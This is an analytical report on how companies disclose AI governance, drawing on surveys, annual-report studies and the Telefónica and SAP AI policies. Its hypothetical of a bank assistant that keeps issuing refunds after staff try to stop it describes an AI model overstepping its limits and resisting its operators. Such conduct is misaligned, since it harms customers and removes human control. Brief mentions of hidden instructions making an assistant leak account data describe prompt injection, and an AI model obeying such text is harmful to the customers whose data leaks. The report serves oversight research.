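The Foundation doesn't break down the 12.4% by region or sector, so regional differences have to be inferred from related measures. Between 19% and 23% of companies in the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe disclose policies that protect workers from AI's harmful effects, compared with 7% to 9% in Latin America, Africa and Asia. About 15% of companies in Europe, the United Kingdom, North America and Australasia disclose policies on the quality of training data, compared with 10% or less elsewhere. In an earlier analysis of 1,000 companies from the same initiative, Thomson Reuters also found companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa ahead, and attributed their lead to regulatory pressure. Only 38% of the American companies in that analysis had published AI policies.

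Australasia and the United Kingdom, rather than continental Europe, lead on policies for sharing data with outside AI suppliers, at about 18%. Every other region is at 12% or below.

Sector differences are larger. In communication services, which includes telecommunications and media, 65% of companies have an AI strategy, compared with 25% in energy. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO suggest that digital and data-rich businesses adopt AI sooner and so face earlier pressure to formalise their controls. An oil company that uses AI only to forecast demand may have less to control than a telephone company with a customer chatbot. That reasoning doesn't apply to an energy company that lets AI adjust equipment, and the survey results don't distinguish between the two kinds of energy company.

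Large companies, which the Foundation defines as those worth at least $50 billion, disclose more than those worth less than $2 billion. Sixty per cent of the large companies have a strategy, compared with 33% of the small ones. The figures are 50.8% and 30% for oversight bodies, and 46.5% and 22% for dedicated governance resources. Large companies may disclose more because they have more money and staff, but region or reporting language could also contribute, since half of the small companies are in Asia and 45% of the large ones are in North America. The published breakdowns cover one factor at a time, so they can't separate these effects from the effect of size.

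### Security, suppliers and the data protection officer

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO say that internal policies on data privacy and security are well established at most companies, but they give no percentage. Those policies mainly protect records and networks, and may not cover attacks through the AI system itself, such as instructions hidden in a customer's message that make an assistant reveal another customer's balance. A taskforce on AI safety and security would be a more direct sign that a company had considered such attacks, but very few companies report having one.

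It is unclear how few companies have a safety and security taskforce. Among the 31% of companies with a dedicated team or resource for AI governance, the Foundation reports that the most common choice was the data protection officer, at 11%. It gives 3.8% for AI ethics committees and 2.5% for safety and security taskforces, apparently as shares of all companies. These percentages cannot be correct as labelled, because 11% of 31% is only 3.4% of all companies, which is less than the 3.8% for ethics committees. Either the 11% is a share of all companies, and there are about 74 taskforces, or the 2.5% is a share only of companies with a dedicated team, and there are about 23.

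A data protection officer oversees how a company handles personal data. The Foundation considers it workable to extend the role to AI, especially at smaller companies, provided that the officer gets suitable training and a formally wider remit. This arrangement is better suited to failures that involve personal data. At the bank with a customer assistant, the officer should notice if the assistant reveals account records. But if the assistant keeps issuing refunds after staff try to halt it, the failure may not involve personal data, and the officer may lack the expertise and authority to cut it off from the payment system.

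Controls on sharing data with AI suppliers are also uncommon. One in five companies with an AI strategy reports a policy on sharing data with outside AI providers, or about 260 companies (9% of the dataset). The share is about 17% in information technology and communication services and 12% or less in finance, although a bank's customer records are among the most sensitive data a supplier could receive. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO suggest that deployers may lack the power or skill to identify risks that arise at the supplier. That is true of the supplier's training data, but the deployer still decides which records to send.

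A good data-sharing policy can limit what the supplier does with the bank's records and how long it keeps them, but it doesn't cover what happens if the supplier's model starts giving dangerous answers or the supplier withdraws it overnight.

Companies probably do more here than they disclose. The Foundation quotes research by the accounting firm EY in which 67% of companies conducted formal risk assessments of third-party models. Assessing a model's risks is different from having a policy on data, and EY's research concentrates on large American companies, but those differences alone can't easily explain a gap between 67% and 9%.

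### No results on misuse or loss of control

The published results contain no figures on misuse or loss of control. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO list eight topics for the survey, including human oversight, security, workforce effects and the environment, but not misuse or loss of control. The Foundation also reprints some of the survey questions as a checklist for investors, but none is about whether a company guards against misuse of its AI systems or could stop a system that no longer responded to its operators.

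Some questions cover topics close to shutdown procedures. One is about staff with the authority to ensure "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" use of AI, and another is about processes that make systems auditable and traceable. A company could describe its shutdown procedure in reply to either, but the results would not count those procedures separately.

The gap probably comes from UNESCO's Recommendation, which places little responsibility on companies for either concern. The Foundation could have cited the OECD's 2024 wording to justify including both.

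The dataset therefore can't be used to show that companies ignore misuse or loss of control. The omission may still affect what they do, because participating companies receive scorecards that compare them with their peers, and investors can use the questions to decide what to press for. A bank gets obvious credit for publishing an AI strategy but not for testing its off switch every month.

### The frameworks companies name

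The survey asks whether a company adheres to any voluntary code, framework or recognised technical standard for AI. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO give two figures for the share that does, 13% in the summary of key statistics and 28.7% in the detailed findings. The lower figure is almost certainly the right one:

- The page with the 28.7% adds that "nearly 9 in 10 companies" name no framework, which fits 13% only.
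- The published sector rates run from 34.4% in communication services down to 2.9% in energy, and most sectors are below 15%. Even if every sector without a published rate matched finance, in third place at 24.1%, the average would be about 22%.
- About 27% of the companies with an AI strategy name a framework. Those companies alone account for nearly 12% of the dataset.

The 28.7% is also the share of companies with impact assessments that report a human-oversight policy, so someone probably copied it to the wrong page. The UN Innovation Network's launch notice for *Responsible AI in practice* gives a third figure, "one in ten", which looks like a loose rounding of the 13%.

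Of the roughly 386 companies that name a framework, 53% name the EU AI Act, although nearly half of those operate outside the EU. Fewer name the risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST (12%) or the AI standards of the international bodies ISO and IEC (10%). The "Other" category, which includes companies' own internal approaches, accounts for 43.6%. Companies could name more than one framework, but about three-quarters named only one.

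The most common answer to a question about voluntary commitments is thus a law. The Foundation takes this as evidence that companies are more likely to follow a framework if it is legally binding. That is plausible, but a company that says it follows a law may only mean that it intends to avoid a fine.

If the ISO and IEC standards rank third with 10%, the OECD principles, UNESCO's Recommendation and the G7 code must each have 10% or less, which is at most about 39 companies each, or 1.3% of the dataset. Hardly any company cites these principles as the source of its commitments, though they may still have influenced companies indirectly, through laws and standards that borrow from them.

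### Investor pressure on digital companies

A company might publish AI principles because its shareholders ask for them. The World Benchmarking Alliance is a non-profit that ranks companies on their social and environmental performance. It tracks 200 influential digital companies, and in 2022 it convened a coalition of investors to press some of them. According to its *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), 44 of the 200 had public AI principles early in 2023, 52 in September 2023 and 71 in September 2024.

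The coalition started with 32 investors and 44 target companies. Within a year and a half, 19 of the 44 had published their first AI principles. By November 2025, the coalition had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion. Of the 76 companies it had approached, 52 had responded, and 31 of those had agreed to a meeting.

The World Benchmarking Alliance reports a correlation between being chosen for this dialogue and publishing principles, and some companies privately confirmed that the pressure had prompted them or sped them up. The private confirmations are better evidence than the correlation, because the campaign began in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and any large digital company had other reasons to write AI principles in the following year. Separating the effect of investor pressure from those other reasons would require comparing the targeted companies with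 similar ones that no investor had contacted.

Principles are the easiest disclosure to ask for, and the Alliance calls them "safe". In 2024 the investors began to ask how companies put their principles into practice. The number of companies with a formal structure for AI governance, such as an ethics committee, rose from 19 in 2023 to 41 in 2024, but the Alliance still found little information on how those structures work. One of the more concrete examples is Spark New Zealand, a telecommunications company whose staff must submit an assessment of a vendor's security, privacy and AI safety when they acquire AI from outside the company.

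Many companies told the investors that they needed no commitment on AI ethics because they used AI only internally and to a limited extent. Companies outside the core technology industries often added that the risks were less material to them and that the standards were immature. The argument has some merit for a firm that uses AI to summarise meetings, but the risk depends on what a system is allowed to do rather than how many systems a company has. A single internal agent with access to the payroll can do considerable harm.

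### Technology companies compared with others

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, compared 25 technology companies with 25 from retail, healthcare, finance and car-making. In *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell reviewed more than 200 formal reports and policies, the latest available on 31 July 2025, but excluded ordinary web pages and publicity. They counted a topic as covered if a document contained any relevant language, even in borderline cases.

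| Topic covered | Technology companies (of 25) | Other companies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to responsible AI | 22 | 10 |
| Board or committee discussion of AI | 15 | 14 |
| Need for human oversight | 10 | 10 |
| Risk of cyber breaches, data loss or IT failure | 23 | 17 |
| Risks and opportunities from customers' use of AI | 11 | 4 |
| Risks and opportunities from suppliers' use of AI | 7 | 3 |

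With 25 companies in each group, a difference of three or four companies could easily be due to chance, but the gap in general commitments is too wide for that. Human oversight is the only safety concern in the table on which the other companies match the technology companies, which suggests that it reaches downstream companies better than most. Among the other companies, it was prominent in healthcare, but only one of the six financial companies listed human oversight of AI-based models as an important way to reduce risk.

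The Partnership found that 40% of the companies it studied mention human oversight, while the Foundation found that 12.4% of those in its larger dataset have an oversight policy. These figures are compatible. The Partnership counted mentions, chose mostly very large companies and gave them the benefit of the doubt, while the Foundation required an explicit policy and covered many smaller firms. Some of the difference is probably also real, because writing that AI needs human oversight is easier than adopting a policy that provides it.

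Allison-Hope and colleagues also found that what companies disclose about AI's effects on people is almost entirely narrative, with few numbers. Readers can therefore seldom confirm that a control is working.

The number of disclosures found also depends on which reports are read. Of the 50 companies, 20 mentioned human oversight. Sixteen did so in an AI report or policy, seven in a sustainability report and five in a financial report, with some mentioning it in more than one. Someone who read only the financial reports would have missed three-quarters of these companies.

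## AI risks in British and American annual reports

Companies disclose most of their risks in annual financial reports, though these reports contain little about human oversight. Among the 50 companies that Allison-Hope and colleagues examined, 41 used a financial report to warn that they might fail to comply with laws on technology. Four gave this warning in a sustainability report, and none did so in an AI report or policy. Commitments to responsible AI showed the opposite pattern. Fifteen companies made one in a financial report, 18 in a sustainability report and 26 in an AI report or policy.

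The law explains much of this difference. A bank can usually choose whether to publish AI principles and what to put in them. But the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires its annual report to describe the principal risks and uncertainties facing the business, and its auditors must confirm that this part of the report is consistent with the accounts. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. These companies can be held legally liable for misstatements.

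Annual reports are therefore more reliable than ethics statements but also narrower. If the bank's customer assistant misled a few hundred people and the mistake cost £200,000 to put right, the bank could reasonably leave it out of the report, because a loss that small would not change an investor's decision. A risk may be missing from an annual report only because the company considers it too small to matter to its shareholders.

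### How the British study classified passages

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) analysed 9,821 annual reports that 1,362 UK-listed companies published between 2020 and early 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the work.

A keyword search found 24,189 passages that contained an AI term, each with the two paragraphs before and after it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash model first classified each passage by whether it described the company's own use of AI, a risk from AI, an AI supplier, harm AI had already caused, or only AI in general. It then sorted the risk passages into ten categories and rated how specific they were.

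To test the classifier, one person labelled 474 passages from 30 reports, and the researchers re-examined every passage where the person's label differed from the classifier's. The classifier found 97% of the passages that mentioned AI risk (its recall), and 82% of the passages it labelled as AI risk were labelled correctly (its precision). It therefore tends to overcount, and one wrongly labelled passage is enough to add a report to the total. The test covered only large companies' reports from 2023 and 2024, so the classifier's accuracy on smaller companies and earlier years is unknown.

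Agreement on the ten risk categories was much weaker, at 0.33. This score is the number of labels that the person and the model both chose, divided by the number that either chose. If the person chose only cybersecurity and the model chose cybersecurity, regulation and reputation, the score would be one third. Jaworski and Sutton found that the model tended to add labels, many of them valid. Its instructions encouraged this by telling it to keep weakly supported categories. The category percentages are therefore rough, and small differences between them mean little.

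### Many more mentions, few more details

| Year of publication | Reports | Any mention of AI | AI risk | Substantive on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,007 | 19.8% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 1,328 | 27.4% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 1,853 | 28.4% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 1,905 | 36.8% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 1,828 | 55.2% | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 1,561 | 65.5% | 41.2% | 4.3% |

The largest jump came in 2024, more than a year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Part of that delay arises because reports are dated by year of publication, so one published in 2023 often covers 2022, as Whittaker points out in *How do UK companies report on AI adoption, risks and harms?* Of the first 339 reports of 2026, 66.4% mentioned AI risk.

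Some companies filed more than one document in a year, but counting companies instead of reports barely changes the 2025 figure (41.6%). Counting only passages that explicitly name AI as the cause of a risk lowers the figure to 30.3%, but the rise since 2020 is still steep.

However, "AI risk" is a broad label here. The most common category in 2025, found in 27.4% of reports, was strategic and competitive risk, which includes the fear of adopting AI too slowly. That fear gives a company a reason to deploy AI faster, and guarding against slow adoption is not among the global principles.

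The classifier also rated each risk passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. Boilerplate could appear unchanged in almost any company's report. *The AI Risk Observatory* gives the example "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". A moderate passage names a particular area of risk but gives little detail. A substantive passage describes a specific risk and a concrete response, such as setting aside £5 million to make three high-risk systems comply with the EU AI Act by a stated date. Both examples are illustrations, not quotations from company reports.

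Among the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, the discussion was boilerplate in 11.0%, moderate in 78.5% and substantive in 10.4%. The typical company names an area of risk but does not describe what it does about it. The substantive share has stayed near 10% since 2023, so the number of substantive discussions has grown in proportion to mentions, but the increase is small.

The 4.3% probably understates how many reports contain a substantive passage. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its passages received, so a report with one substantive passage and three moderate ones counts as moderate. They tested the model's labels against human judgement but published no such test for these ratings, and they acknowledge that the line between moderate and substantive is subjective.

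A passage can also be rated substantive without showing that a control works. In one example that the researchers gave the model, a lender requires human review of every AI-generated credit decision above £50,000. This is a concrete form of oversight with a clear threshold, but the lender doesn't say who reviews the decisions or whether the reviews have taken place, so the passage is closer to a detailed promise. The model could also rate a future commitment as substantive if it had a specific target or deadline. But a detailed description of a shutdown procedure would be rated moderate at best if the company didn't describe the danger.

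Jaworski and Sutton offer several explanations for the lack of detail: cautious language may be the norm in annual reports, boards may not yet have much to report, and specific statements could expose a company to lawsuits or unsettle its investors. The reports alone can't show which explanation is right. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, the revised UK Corporate Governance Code requires boards that apply it to declare whether their material internal controls have worked effectively. These declarations could supply some of the missing evidence, but only where a board considers its AI controls material.

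In 2025, 6.4% of reports (11 of 171) from companies on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, mentioned AI risk, compared with 68.6% of reports from the FTSE 100, the index of the exchange's largest companies. Although few AIM reports mentioned AI risk, about 52 of the 171 described the company's own use of AI. AIM companies, like larger ones, must by law describe their principal risks, but the Governance Code does not bind them. The AIM figures are less certain than those for large companies because the researchers' main data supplier covered only about 28% of AIM companies.

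### Cyberattacks, failures and suppliers

Three of the ten categories are close to the concerns in the global principles, but each combines several problems.

| Category | Share of reports, 2020 | Share of reports, 2025 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.9% | 25.7% | AI-assisted attacks and fraud; attacks on the company's own AI systems |
| Operational and technical failure | 1.6% | 24.2% | Errors, unreliable output, failed integration, unsafe use by employees |
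| Third-party dependence | 0.3% | 12.2% | Reliance on a few AI suppliers, difficulty in switching, failures passed on by suppliers |

The cybersecurity figure combines misuse with AI security because the researchers don't count attacks on AI systems separately. A bank that warns of more convincing phishing emails is in the same category as one that warns of hidden instructions hijacking its AI assistant. Companies commonly cite AI-enabled phishing and AI-accelerated fraud, which suggests that many of these passages describe the company as a victim of other people's AI, as the disclosures of the world's largest companies do.

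Third-party dependence is the category most specific to deployers. For the bank, it would be the risk that its supplier withdraws the model behind the assistant or passes on a fault. About 190 reports mentioned this kind of risk in 2025, while about 300 mentioned an AI supplier. Microsoft appeared in 98 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. Another 65 reports indicated that the company relied on an outside supplier without naming it.

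These counts are too low to show how much British companies depend on each supplier, because most reports that mention AI don't name a supplier. They suggest that a failure at Microsoft could affect many companies at once, but customers and investors could seldom identify those companies from annual reports.

### No category for loss of control

None of the ten categories covers loss of control. If the bank's assistant kept issuing refunds after staff tried to stop it, the classifier would probably put the risk under operational and technical failure, along with chatbots that give wrong answers. So some of the 24.2% could concern systems that operators can't stop, but the published figures don't show how many.

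Jaworski and Sutton tested whether their ten categories had missed anything important. They took 100 passages about AI risk from the human-labelled set and asked the model to invent its own labels without seeing the categories. It succeeded with 96 passages and produced 107 labels, many of them near-duplicates. The researchers merged these by hand into eight themes, including cybersecurity and fraud, workforce effects and dependence on third parties. They found no leftover group of labels that suggested a missing category.

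The test provides some evidence that loss of control was not a major theme in those passages. It can't show that the theme is absent from the other reports, for several reasons:

- **Sample size.** A topic that made up one in every hundred AI risk passages would have more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in a random sample of 96. These passages also came from only 15 companies, which makes missing a rare topic more likely.
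- **Known omissions.** Four of the ten existing categories did not emerge as themes either, and one of them was operational and technical failure. If the test could miss a risk found in almost a quarter of reports in 2025, it could easily miss a rarer one that belongs in the same category.
- **Dates.** The passages came from reports published in 2023 and 2024. Many of those appeared before May 2024, when the OECD added its clause on overriding AI systems.
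- **Merging.** With 107 labels reduced to eight themes, a single label about an uncontrollable system could have disappeared into a broader theme such as model ethics.

Jaworski and Sutton have published all 24,189 passages, so better evidence would be easy to obtain. A researcher could search them for words such as "override", "shut down" and "autonomous", and read the matching passages. The same search could cover human oversight, which also has no category.

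### American filings

American companies make comparable disclosures in Form 10-K, the annual report they file with the SEC. Jaworski and Sutton consider one analysis of these filings the most comparable to their own. It covered more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in the 2024 filings. That is close to the British figure for 2025, although this analysis used a keyword search rather than a language model to classify passages.

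Large American companies also mention AI risk more often than they used to. *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), from the business research group The Conference Board, reports that 72% of S&P 500 companies flag AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. A later Conference Board release, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, raises the 2025 figure to 83% and reports that fewer than 3% disclose AI expertise among their directors. Andrew Jones, who wrote the underlying report, said that many companies were still working out "who owns oversight" and how staff should escalate problems, both of which a working control would have to settle.

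Two of the researchers behind the larger analysis labelled the AI passages in 50 companies' 10-K filings by hand. Their sample combined ten leading technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random and 20 that mentioned AI only as a risk. The filings averaged 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competitive risks, five on risks to society and two on reputational risks. A company could thus write at length about AI risk while mainly discussing the cost of complying with AI laws and the danger of falling behind its rivals.

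When the technology companies did discuss harm to society, they often attributed it to misuse by others or to faulty outside data, and seldom to their own systems. Meta, for example, warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over" how third parties use AI technologies. That warning is fair for a model that anyone can download, but it omits the decisions Meta makes before release. Companies outside technology more often acknowledged that AI systems can be opaque, biased or unreliable. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment company, admitted that neither its manager nor the businesses it invests in could "fully validate" how AI turns inputs into outputs. This is unusually frank about the limits of human oversight, but the quoted passage contains no safeguard.

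The 50 filings also provide some evidence on loss of control. The researchers used a list of risks that includes dangerous capabilities and interactions between several AI systems, and they found no mention of either. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the finding that non-developers among the world's largest companies don't mention loss of control.

### Harm that has already happened

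Companies mostly describe AI risk as something that might happen. The classifier found descriptions of actual harm in only seven of 9,821 British reports. Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, repeated that number when the dataset was launched in April 2026, but it was too high. Jaworski and Sutton read the nine passages behind it and found that only five, from four reports, described incidents that AI had caused.

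Four reports in more than six years is far too few to reflect how often AI systems fail. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared American companies' disclosures with incidents from three public databases. Of the 1,901 incidents involving a company that had filed reports with the SEC both before and after the event, the companies reported only 33 (1.7%).

The researchers also checked whether companies had warned of the relevant type of risk in advance. For half of the incidents, no company involved disclosed that type of risk before or after the event. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Even the 67% figure overstates disclosure, because a general warning about unreliable AI counts as a match for a specific failure.

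Companies can treat misuse narrowly, as their handling of fraud shows. In most fraud incidents, someone misused the company's AI system to harm others, for instance by running deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. In 42% of fraud cases, the company never disclosed the risk type. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the cost falls on the victims and rarely reaches the company, partly because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

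Companies seldom say more about a type of risk after an incident involving it. In 845 cases, a company disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. The company left the passage unchanged in 45% of these cases, and in another 44% it changed the wording without adding anything about that type of risk.

Companies gave the least warning when they had only deployed an AI system. They had disclosed the risk type beforehand in 24% of those incidents, compared with 58% of incidents where they had provided the system. Part of this gap may reflect which companies are involved, since five large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Tesla, account for 76% of the incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues also suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. Such warnings would not cover the risk that a provider changes the behaviour of a bought-in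 AI system without telling the company that uses it.

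## The wording of company AI policies in different countries

A company's commitments about its own use of AI belong in its AI policy, which sets rules for staff and sometimes for suppliers and customers, whereas its annual report covers risks to the company. Few of these policies are public. Of the 539 documents that Saeri and colleagues collected from 200 large companies, 45 were corporate policies and 64 were overviews of AI or statements of principle.

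### Comparisons of many texts

Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) made the largest of the text comparisons, *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry*, using documents from 160 companies in 14 sectors and on several continents. They looked first for a company's official guidelines on generative AI. If they found none, they used a statement from its website or, failing that, an interview with its head in a prominent news outlet. They replaced companies that had none of these, so the collection can't show how many companies lack a policy.

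Judging by the titles, much of the collection isn't policy. Of the ten banking documents, only HSBC's is plainly a set of principles. JPMorgan Chase's is a news item about restricting its staff's use of ChatGPT, Mizuho's is one about letting 45,000 employees use generative AI, and Westpac's is an article on the future of banking. The African entries in healthcare, technology, finance and publishing also include material that isn't policy, such as a strategic agreement from the Nigerian payments company Flutterwave and a report that the South African news site News24 will use AI to moderate comments. The list also wrongly places State Bank of India in Japan. A news item about ChatGPT that doesn't mention a way to stop a system is not evidence that the bank's rules lack one.

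The method is also much more useful for finding what distinguishes a hospital's guidelines from a publisher's than for finding shared commitments. Jiao and colleagues split the documents into words, removed very common ones and reduced the rest to their roots. They then weighted each word by how often it appeared in a document and how rare it was in the others, and grouped the words by these weights. A term that every company uses, such as "human", therefore gets the lowest weight. With the software's default formula, a word found in only four of the 160 documents counts about four and a half times as much as one found in all of them.

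The software also removes common words such as "who", "when", "will", "should" and "not", which are the main words that distinguish a mention from a promise or a working control. It removes "off" too, so "switch off" becomes "switch".

In their qualitative reading, Jiao and colleagues found that companies in finance, healthcare and technology were keen on generative AI, while those in manufacturing and utilities were more cautious, worrying about job losses, data security and the erosion of human oversight. This is some evidence that two of the four safety concerns reach industries far from AI development, though it doesn't show what the companies do about them.

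*Evaluation of Document Similarity* (Suzuki, 2023) compared companies' AI ethics guidelines directly with UNESCO's Recommendation. Suzuki, working at the University of Tokyo on a project funded by the electronics company NEC, collected guidelines from 49 technology companies between December 2022 and April 2023. Some of these companies, such as BMW and AT&T, are better known for using AI than for building large models. A language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how close each guideline was in meaning to each of the Recommendation's ten principles.

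Privacy had the highest average score, at 0.70, and sustainability the lowest, at 0.56. Safety and security scored 0.64 and human oversight 0.63. UNESCO has no separate principle on misuse or on stopping a system, so neither has a score.

Suzuki predicted an overall average below 0.50 and considers the actual average of about 0.65 better than expected. But Suzuki has no baseline for comparison, such as the score of an AI guideline that deliberately leaves oversight out. Guidelines that scored high on one principle also tended to score high on all the others, with an average correlation of 0.87. Suzuki takes this to mean that the principles depend on one another, but a simpler explanation is that the score mostly measures how much a document sounds like AI ethics in general.

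The rankings within each document are more informative, because they remove that general effect. Privacy was the closest match in 23 of the 49 guidelines. Human oversight was the closest match in only two, and it ranked in the bottom half of the ten principles in 36. UNESCO's phrasing could still explain some of this, since a principle written in everyday business language would score well everywhere. Suzuki attributes privacy's lead to data protection laws that were already in force and companies' wish to avoid penalties. Suzuki also observed that most of the companies gave no clear action plans, requirements or criteria for meeting their principles.

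*The Evolution of AI Governance* (Chesterman, Gao and colleagues, 2024) traces how the practice of publishing AI policy documents spread among governments and companies. An earlier study, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, scored 112 documents from 25 countries for 25 ethical concepts. It found that private-sector texts emphasised issues facing clients and technical fixes, while texts from non-governmental organisations covered a wider range of ethical concerns. Suzuki counted only 26 private-sector documents among the 112.

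AI policies differ greatly between sectors, even within one country. *The fragmentation of responsible AI* covers 80 policies from organisations in eight sectors in the United Kingdom and identifies 31 distinct principles, only ten of which appear in more than half the documents. The researchers chose policies that were current at the Seoul summit in May 2024, less than three weeks after ministers adopted the OECD's clause on overriding AI systems. Hardly any organisation could have adopted that clause by then, so the study is best read as a record of policies just before the change.

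The number of companies with AI principles to compare is growing slowly. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, nine of the 200 digital companies it tracks published AI principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024. The nine, which include the South African telephone company MTN and e& of the United Arab Emirates, brought the total to 77. Only 38 companies had committed to any regional or international AI framework, and 24 explained how they govern AI internally.

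### Two policies compared

Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, and SAP, the German business software company, both publish AI rules that cite the OECD and UNESCO. Neither trains frontier models. Telefónica's *Artificial Intelligence Principles* are a few pages long and date from 26 June 2024. SAP has revised its rules more often. Its *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics Policy* first appeared in 2022, and the third version took effect on 15 June 2026.

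The policies of two large European companies that voluntarily disclose this much can illustrate how such commitments are worded, but not how common the wording is, least of all in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

| Question | Telefónica (2024) | SAP (year of version) |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Mention: "appropriate to each AI use case, is crucial" | Promise: "human oversight shall be introduced" (2022) |
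| Loss of control | Absent | Promise to test for "unintended behavior"; mention of overriding decisions (2022) |
| Misuse | Absent | Promise: terms set "permitted and prohibited usage" by customers (2026) |
| AI security | Promise: "robust against attacks or manipulation attempts" | At least a mention: "Safety and Security" is a principle (2026) |
| Who may stop a system | Nobody named | Executive Board may "prohibit" a use case (2022) |
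| Bought AI | "third-party components" | Supplier AI that SAP embeds, sells or uses itself (2026) |
| Global principles cited | OECD, UNESCO, Council of Europe | UNESCO, OECD (2026) |

None of the entries is a working control. A policy alone could hardly contain one, because a company writes it before there is any evidence to report. Telefónica comes close to recognising this when it writes that its governance model makes auditing easier through "proof and evidence that document the process", but it doesn't publish that evidence.

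**Telefónica** makes a firm commitment on only one of the four concerns, security. It commits to following its general security policy when it builds AI systems and to protecting them against manipulation as well as ordinary attacks. For a customer assistant, manipulation should include instructions hidden in a message. Telefónica states only what it believes about human oversight. The closest it comes to addressing loss of control is saying that it will "strive to ensure the correct functioning" of its AI systems throughout their life, which concerns reliability rather than the ability to stop a system.

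Telefónica may once have had a commitment on misuse. An undated infographic, *Our Artificial Intelligence Principles*, appears to summarise an earlier version of its principles and says "We contribute to preventing improper use of technology". The 2024 text has no equivalent. In the infographic, Telefónica also says it confirms "the veracity of the logic and the data" that its suppliers use, whereas in 2024 it only strives to make systems with third-party components work correctly.

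Telefónica's *We have updated our artificial intelligence principles* describes the 2024 revision as a stronger commitment across the whole value chain. The new text also covers AI products that Telefónica sells, but its commitment on suppliers is weaker, probably because the old promise had become impossible to keep. A telephone company could perhaps check the logic of a supplier's model for predicting which customers will leave, but it can't confirm the data used to build a large language model. That difficulty doesn't explain why the revision dropped the line on improper use, because Telefónica still decides what its customers may do with its products.

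Telefónica's *AI Governance Model* adds some of the procedures that the principles lack. The company identifies the AI solutions in use across the group, assesses their risks, chooses measures to reduce them and checks that systems meet the requirements before deployment. These steps also cover AI that it buys. Identifying the AI in use may be the hardest step, and the company can't check a tool before deployment if it doesn't know about it. Jiao and colleagues cite a Salesforce survey in which more than half of those who had adopted generative AI used unapproved tools at work.

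The same page describes four levels of decision-making, from lowest to highest: a compliance and data officer in each business area, a technical data protection team, the area's privacy committee and an executive committee. The first three focus on personal data, so this structure has the same weakness as handing AI to a data protection officer. Telefónica doesn't specify which level could disconnect a faulty system.

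**SAP.** SAP based the 2022 version of its AI policy on its own 2018 guiding principles, then updated the policy in 2024 to align with UNESCO's Recommendation. The 2026 version has ten principles with almost the same titles as UNESCO's, in the same order. The main difference is that SAP's first principle is now only "Proportionality", while UNESCO's is "Proportionality and Do No Harm". SAP also considered the OECD principles, the EU AI Act and American and international standards for this version, but it kept UNESCO's ten headings and added no heading for the OECD's clause on overriding a system.

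In 2022, SAP's rules applied only to AI it had developed itself. They now also apply to suppliers' AI that SAP builds into its products, resells or uses internally. However, SAP says that how much control it has depends on who trained or developed each component.

SAP has become firmer about what it expects of customers. In 2022, it acknowledged that it might know little about how they used its AI, offered to educate and advise them, and reserved the right to act if they violated its principles. In 2026, it wrote that "Customers are solely responsible for using AI Systems within intended purpose". Suppose a bank buys SAP software containing another developer's language model. SAP's ethical rules cover that model, but if a bank employee uses it to write fraudulent letters, SAP regards the bank as responsible. SAP can prohibit this in its terms, but the bank can notice it more easily.

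SAP's 2022 policy contains unusually specific rules on autonomy. Before a system goes into use, staff must define its "decision-making degrees of freedom", or which decisions it may take. When two or more AI systems are connected, the policy calls for additional testing of each system and of the whole. For example, a bank that connected its AI assistant to its AI payment software would also test the two together, since each might behave well alone. This rule was an early response to the risks of interacting AI agents, which almost no large company acknowledges even now.

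SAP also assigned responsibility for difficult cases in 2022. An AI Ethics Office could take a use case to a steering committee, which could refer it to the company's Sustainability Council and finally to the Executive Board. The steering committee also had to send the council regular written updates. This procedure is sensible for deciding whether to sell a product, but far too slow for stopping an assistant that starts emptying accounts overnight. The 2026 version has a section on incident management and corrective measures, which the first version's table of contents did not list. That section is the natural place to give someone the authority to stop a system immediately.

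SAP's guide for employees and partners, *AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2023, updated May 2026), gives more of the practical detail. It says that every AI use case must complete an impact assessment at the start of development. It also describes a channel through which anyone affected by an SAP system, inside or outside the company, can raise a concern anonymously. Few companies disclose any channel for complaints about AI. The handbook is guidance, though, and doesn't replace SAP's policies. It also cites SAP's place among the 12.4% of companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's dataset with a human-oversight policy as recognition of its work, so a disclosure survey can give companies a reason to publish a policy.

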